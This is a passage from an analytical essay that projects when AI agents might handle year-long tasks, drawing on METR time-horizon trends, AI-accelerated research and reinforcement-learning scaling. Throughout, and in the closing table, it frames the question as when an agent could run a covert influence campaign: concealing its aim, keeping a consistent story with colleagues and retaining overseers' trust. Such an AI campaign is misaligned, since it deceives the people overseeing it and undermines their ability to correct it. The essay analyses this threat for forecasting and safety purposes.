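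### Real work instead of benchmarks

A constant gap between benchmarks and real work delays every milestone by the same amount. Naam found a 33-fold gap at OpenAI. That is five doublings, which take 18 months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one. Naam measured the gap at 80% success, so an agent that had to be that reliable would face this delay on top of the one from the reliability requirement. It would reach tasks that take a work-year in October 2030 at the faster rate and May 2034 at the slower one.

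After the corrections for task familiarity, impossible tasks and the choice of index, a gap of only a few-fold seemed more likely. A fourfold gap adds two doublings, which take seven months at the faster rate.

But the gap may be growing, as Naam argues, and even a small difference in growth rates eventually matters more than a large gap today. In the rough curves fitted earlier to OpenAI's success rates, the company's internal 50% horizon doubled about every five months and its internal 80% horizon only about every 19 months. If those rates continued, the 50% horizon would reach a work-year around the end of 2030 and the 80% horizon in about 2046.

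Four success rates are too few to support a twenty-year projection, but both dates come from the same records of the same agents. If dependable performance on real work does grow that slowly, METR's headline trend is a poor guide to when an agent could run a campaign that one failure might end.

The projected dates depend on the kind of work as well as its messiness. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Each factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or a year at the faster rate. If an agent's horizon were a hundred times shorter for winning a manager's trust than for programming, and both grew at this rate, trust would lag two years behind the software dates. Nobody has measured either the gap or the rate for trust.

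### Dividing the work into shorter pieces

Treating a campaign as a series of shorter tasks brings the dates forward. If a week of connected work were enough, as it might be for a finance agent with good notes, the required 50% horizon would be 40 hours. Agents would reach that after half a doubling, in January 2027 at the faster rate and March 2027 at the slower one.

In her March 2026 post, Cotra argued that longer human tasks are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the result of the last. A simple browser game that takes a day to build has separate parts, but changes to one keep affecting the others. A month-long project often benefits from a design document and a list of separate jobs, and teams almost always break up projects that take several work-years. Cotra thought very few tasks were inherently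 year-long, though a mathematician's work on one hard conjecture might be.

In an extreme version of this argument, the work-year threshold would not matter. Once agents could consistently do tasks of about 80 hours, some could manage others and assign them pieces of a project, and together they could make progress on projects of any size. If "consistently" means 80% success, and the chance of failure is constant for each hour of task length, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 250 hours, which the faster trend reaches in November 2027.

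Cotra thought that dividing a project into separate written tasks probably would not work completely, because people benefit from understanding more of the project than the tasks convey. She suggested that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months, which would make the planning the hardest single task. Agents' task length would have to double 3.6 times to reach two work-months, which would happen at the end of 2027 on the faster trend and in January 2029 on the slower one.

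Agents have already reached these task lengths on some kinds of work. Cotra thought in March that their horizon exceeded 100 hours on extremely well-specified software, such as a compiler, and the mathematical projects later that year involved far more than a work-year of human labour. The hidden part of a campaign lacks the open goals and automatic checks that made this possible, so it is probably closer to the case where planning takes two months than to the case where it takes a week.

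One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need, since adding people shortens a project only where the work can be divided. This measure would help with large software projects but would be misleading for influence campaigns, because a team of any size would have to wait two years for eight quarterly meetings, and most of that wait requires no skill.

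### Growth that speeds up by itself

Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. One reason is that the skills an agent needs for a month-long project, such as planning and noticing mistakes, may be nearly all it needs for a year-long one. If each doubling took a fraction r less time than the last, n doublings would take

$$D\,\frac{1-(1-r)^n}{r}$$

With D at 3.6 months and r at an illustrative 10%, agents would reach the work-month in August 2027 and the work-year in April 2028. The first date moves by only three weeks, but the second moves by five months. The formula also gives an infinite horizon after 36 months, which could mean that agents could by then finish any task a person could, or just that the formula no longer applied.

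METR's data up to March 2025 fitted steady exponential growth better than faster-than-exponential growth. The original AI 2027 scenario included a faster-than-exponential line on which the 80% horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes 80% of the time, reached four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, which one commenter called strong evidence against that line. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes.

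### AI that speeds up AI research

A more specific reason to expect acceleration is that agents now do part of the work of improving agents. In a study of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times and that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

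In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra worked out how much more productive the researchers must have become. She had not contributed to METR's study and had seen only its public version. AI progress comes partly from larger amounts of computing power and partly from better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, doubling the overall pace requires them to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

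$$\sqrt{L\,C}$$

where L is labour and C is computing power for experiments. With C growing as before, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour.

Cotra then raised her estimate of the speed-up to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is surprisingly close to the roughly 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally reported, although she stressed that her estimate was very uncertain and that people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

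If better agents keep producing better research, which in turn produces better agents, progress could keep speeding up. If the pace of progress doubled again immediately, so that the horizon doubled every 1.8 months, agents would reach work-year tasks in late October 2027, eleven months earlier than on the unchanged trend.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A company with such a system would rather rely entirely on it than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the group's most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35%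 to 65% chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

METR's study was the main reason for the change. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. They had earlier forecast a less than 4% chance of this happening by November 2026. They then tried several ways of projecting what would come next.

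| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in staff estimates of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the shift in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in AI's help with research per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
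| Keep only those runs of the group's main model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method gives a later date if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. The methods agree fairly well, but most depend on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic's staff, so an error in either would affect several rows at once.

The acceleration also may not yet appear in the relevant trend. METR's November doubling time for public models is no shorter than its January estimate for models since 2024, so it is no evidence that the pace has doubled. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise a steady pace, but he argues that the acceleration becomes clear once Anthropic's internal models are included.

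METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Cotra's own argument also includes a factor that could slow progress. Ideas become harder to find while the number of human researchers grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new speed.

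METR's estimate is good evidence that research at Anthropic is already moving faster, weaker evidence that the pace will soon double again, and even weaker evidence that the gains will extend to work whose results a computer can't check. A company could automate its research with agents that write excellent code and run thousands of experiments but are very bad at explaining an odd request to a suspicious manager.

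### A slowdown when reinforcement learning gets expensive

The main argument for slower growth is that developers can't keep expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, as fast as they have. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of the computing power used for training, so developers could multiply it many times without buying chips at the same rate. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total training compute. If this one-time expansion produced the recent speed-up, the doubling time for task lengths could return to about seven months.

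In line with this explanation, Epoch AI saw a speed-up in programming and mathematics but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on that setup. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

The effect on the dates depends on when the slowdown begins. If the doubling time rose to seven months immediately, agents would reach work-year tasks in July 2030. If it stayed at 3.6 months until the end of 2027 and then rose to seven, agents would still reach work-month tasks in September 2027. Their time horizon would be about 350 hours, or two work-months, by the end of that year, and they would reach work-year tasks in June 2029. A slowdown would therefore have to start very soon to make much difference to a campaign that needs only a few weeks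 of connected work.

Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning explains so much of the growth in task lengths. Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning by August 2025, yet he saw no very large jump in ability. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. If the expansion raised the growth rate by only about half, ending the expansion would lower the rate by about the same amount, and AI's help with research might make up the difference.

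METR's record also shows no slowdown yet. METR rejects an S-shaped curve for the trend partly for this reason, and partly because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This makes a plateau hard to predict from the trend, but it also means the trend would give little warning of one. The argument from computing power therefore depends on how much of it reinforcement learning already uses, which developers rarely publish.

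### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Greenblatt saw reasonably good arguments that expanded reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. METR's first estimate for GPT-5 that month was 2 hours 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short. Six months later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and the horizon passed eight hours.

In 2026, forecasters more often underestimated progress. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a research speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. Its 2025 projection for the 80% horizon was much too high, but it calculates that the research speed-up is now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

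Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 are the easiest to compare with METR's new result. In January, her median forecast was a time horizon of 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend, because growth might have sped up. By March she thought this much too low, because Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, and had solved four of them reliably. She guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, although she doubted that METR could build enough hard tasks to measure it.

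METR's November figure of 27 hours is within 13% of Cotra's January median and about a quarter of her March guess. Both forecasts concerned tasks like those in METR's January suite, but the November figure comes from new and harder tasks, so its closeness to the January median doesn't show that the January forecast was right. For the March forecast to be right, the change of tasks would have to have lowered the estimate by a factor of 3.7. That is possible, but METR's previous revision of the suite changed the estimate for GPT-5 much less, raising it by 55%.

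METR also published with six weeks left in the year. If the 27-hour figure is for GPT-6 Astra, the 3.6-month trend implies about 57 hours for a model released on 31 December. That would be above the 40 hours at the top of Cotra's January range but far below 100 hours.

Where these horizon forecasts missed by one or two doublings, the error was about four to seven months at the current rate, and most of the forecasts were made less than a year ahead. Tasks that take a work-year are more than six doublings away, so their projected date should have a wider margin of error.

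### The premises together

Each premise adds or removes doublings, so we can add their effects together. If an agent needs an 80% chance of finishing a single year-long task, and real work is four times as demanding as benchmarks, it needs 9.8 doublings, which takes until November 2029 at the faster rate and August 2032 at the slower one. If week-long pieces and a 50% success rate are enough, the date is January 2027. If the agent needs 99% success and the full 33-fold gap applies, the date is early 2032 at the faster rate and early 2037 at the slower one. The first case seems the most reasonable for a long, connected project, but its inputs are judgments.

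Covert influence could become feasible later or earlier than year-long software tasks. An agent might be able to finish a year's programming but not to keep its story consistent with five colleagues. Or covert influence might require only a few weeks of connected work, so that an agent would have the necessary skill much sooner. An agent would also need time to carry out a campaign after becoming capable of it. If it became capable in September 2027 and needed eight quarterly meetings, it would finish in late 2029 at the earliest, and overseers could discover it throughout.

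The table shows how changing each premise shifts the projected date for work-year tasks from October 2028, which assumes a 50% chance of success and a 3.6-month doubling time.

| Premise | Effect on the date if it is wrong | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| The horizon was 27 hours in November 2026 | Four months either way for an error of a factor of 2.3 | Yes, with a wide margin of error |
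| The horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months | 21 months later at a seven-month doubling time | Only up to about a day of human work |
| Each doubling of task length is equally hard | 14 months earlier with a flat stretch like the one between two and 30 minutes; a steep stretch could add years | Not beyond a few days |
| Research does not speed up further | 11 months earlier if the pace doubles at once | METR estimated the current speed-up at one company; nobody can yet measure the next one |
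| Reinforcement learning keeps paying off | Eight months later if growth slows at the end of 2027 | No |
| A 50% chance of success is enough | Six months later for 80% and 22 months later for 99%, under a constant hazard | METR has measured 80% horizons for short tasks, but not 99% horizons |
| Benchmark results carry over to real work | Seven months later for a fourfold gap, 18 months for a 33-fold gap | Partly, from OpenAI's and Google's records |
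| The work can't be divided | 20 months earlier if week-long pieces are enough | For software and mathematics, but not for covert campaigns |
| Concealment improves as fast as software skill | Unknown | Only for short problems solved without written reasoning |
| The agent keeps the same aim for the whole campaign | Unknown | No |
| People keep giving the agent access and trust | Unknown, and the campaign's own length comes on top | Only in human cases, which may not carry over |
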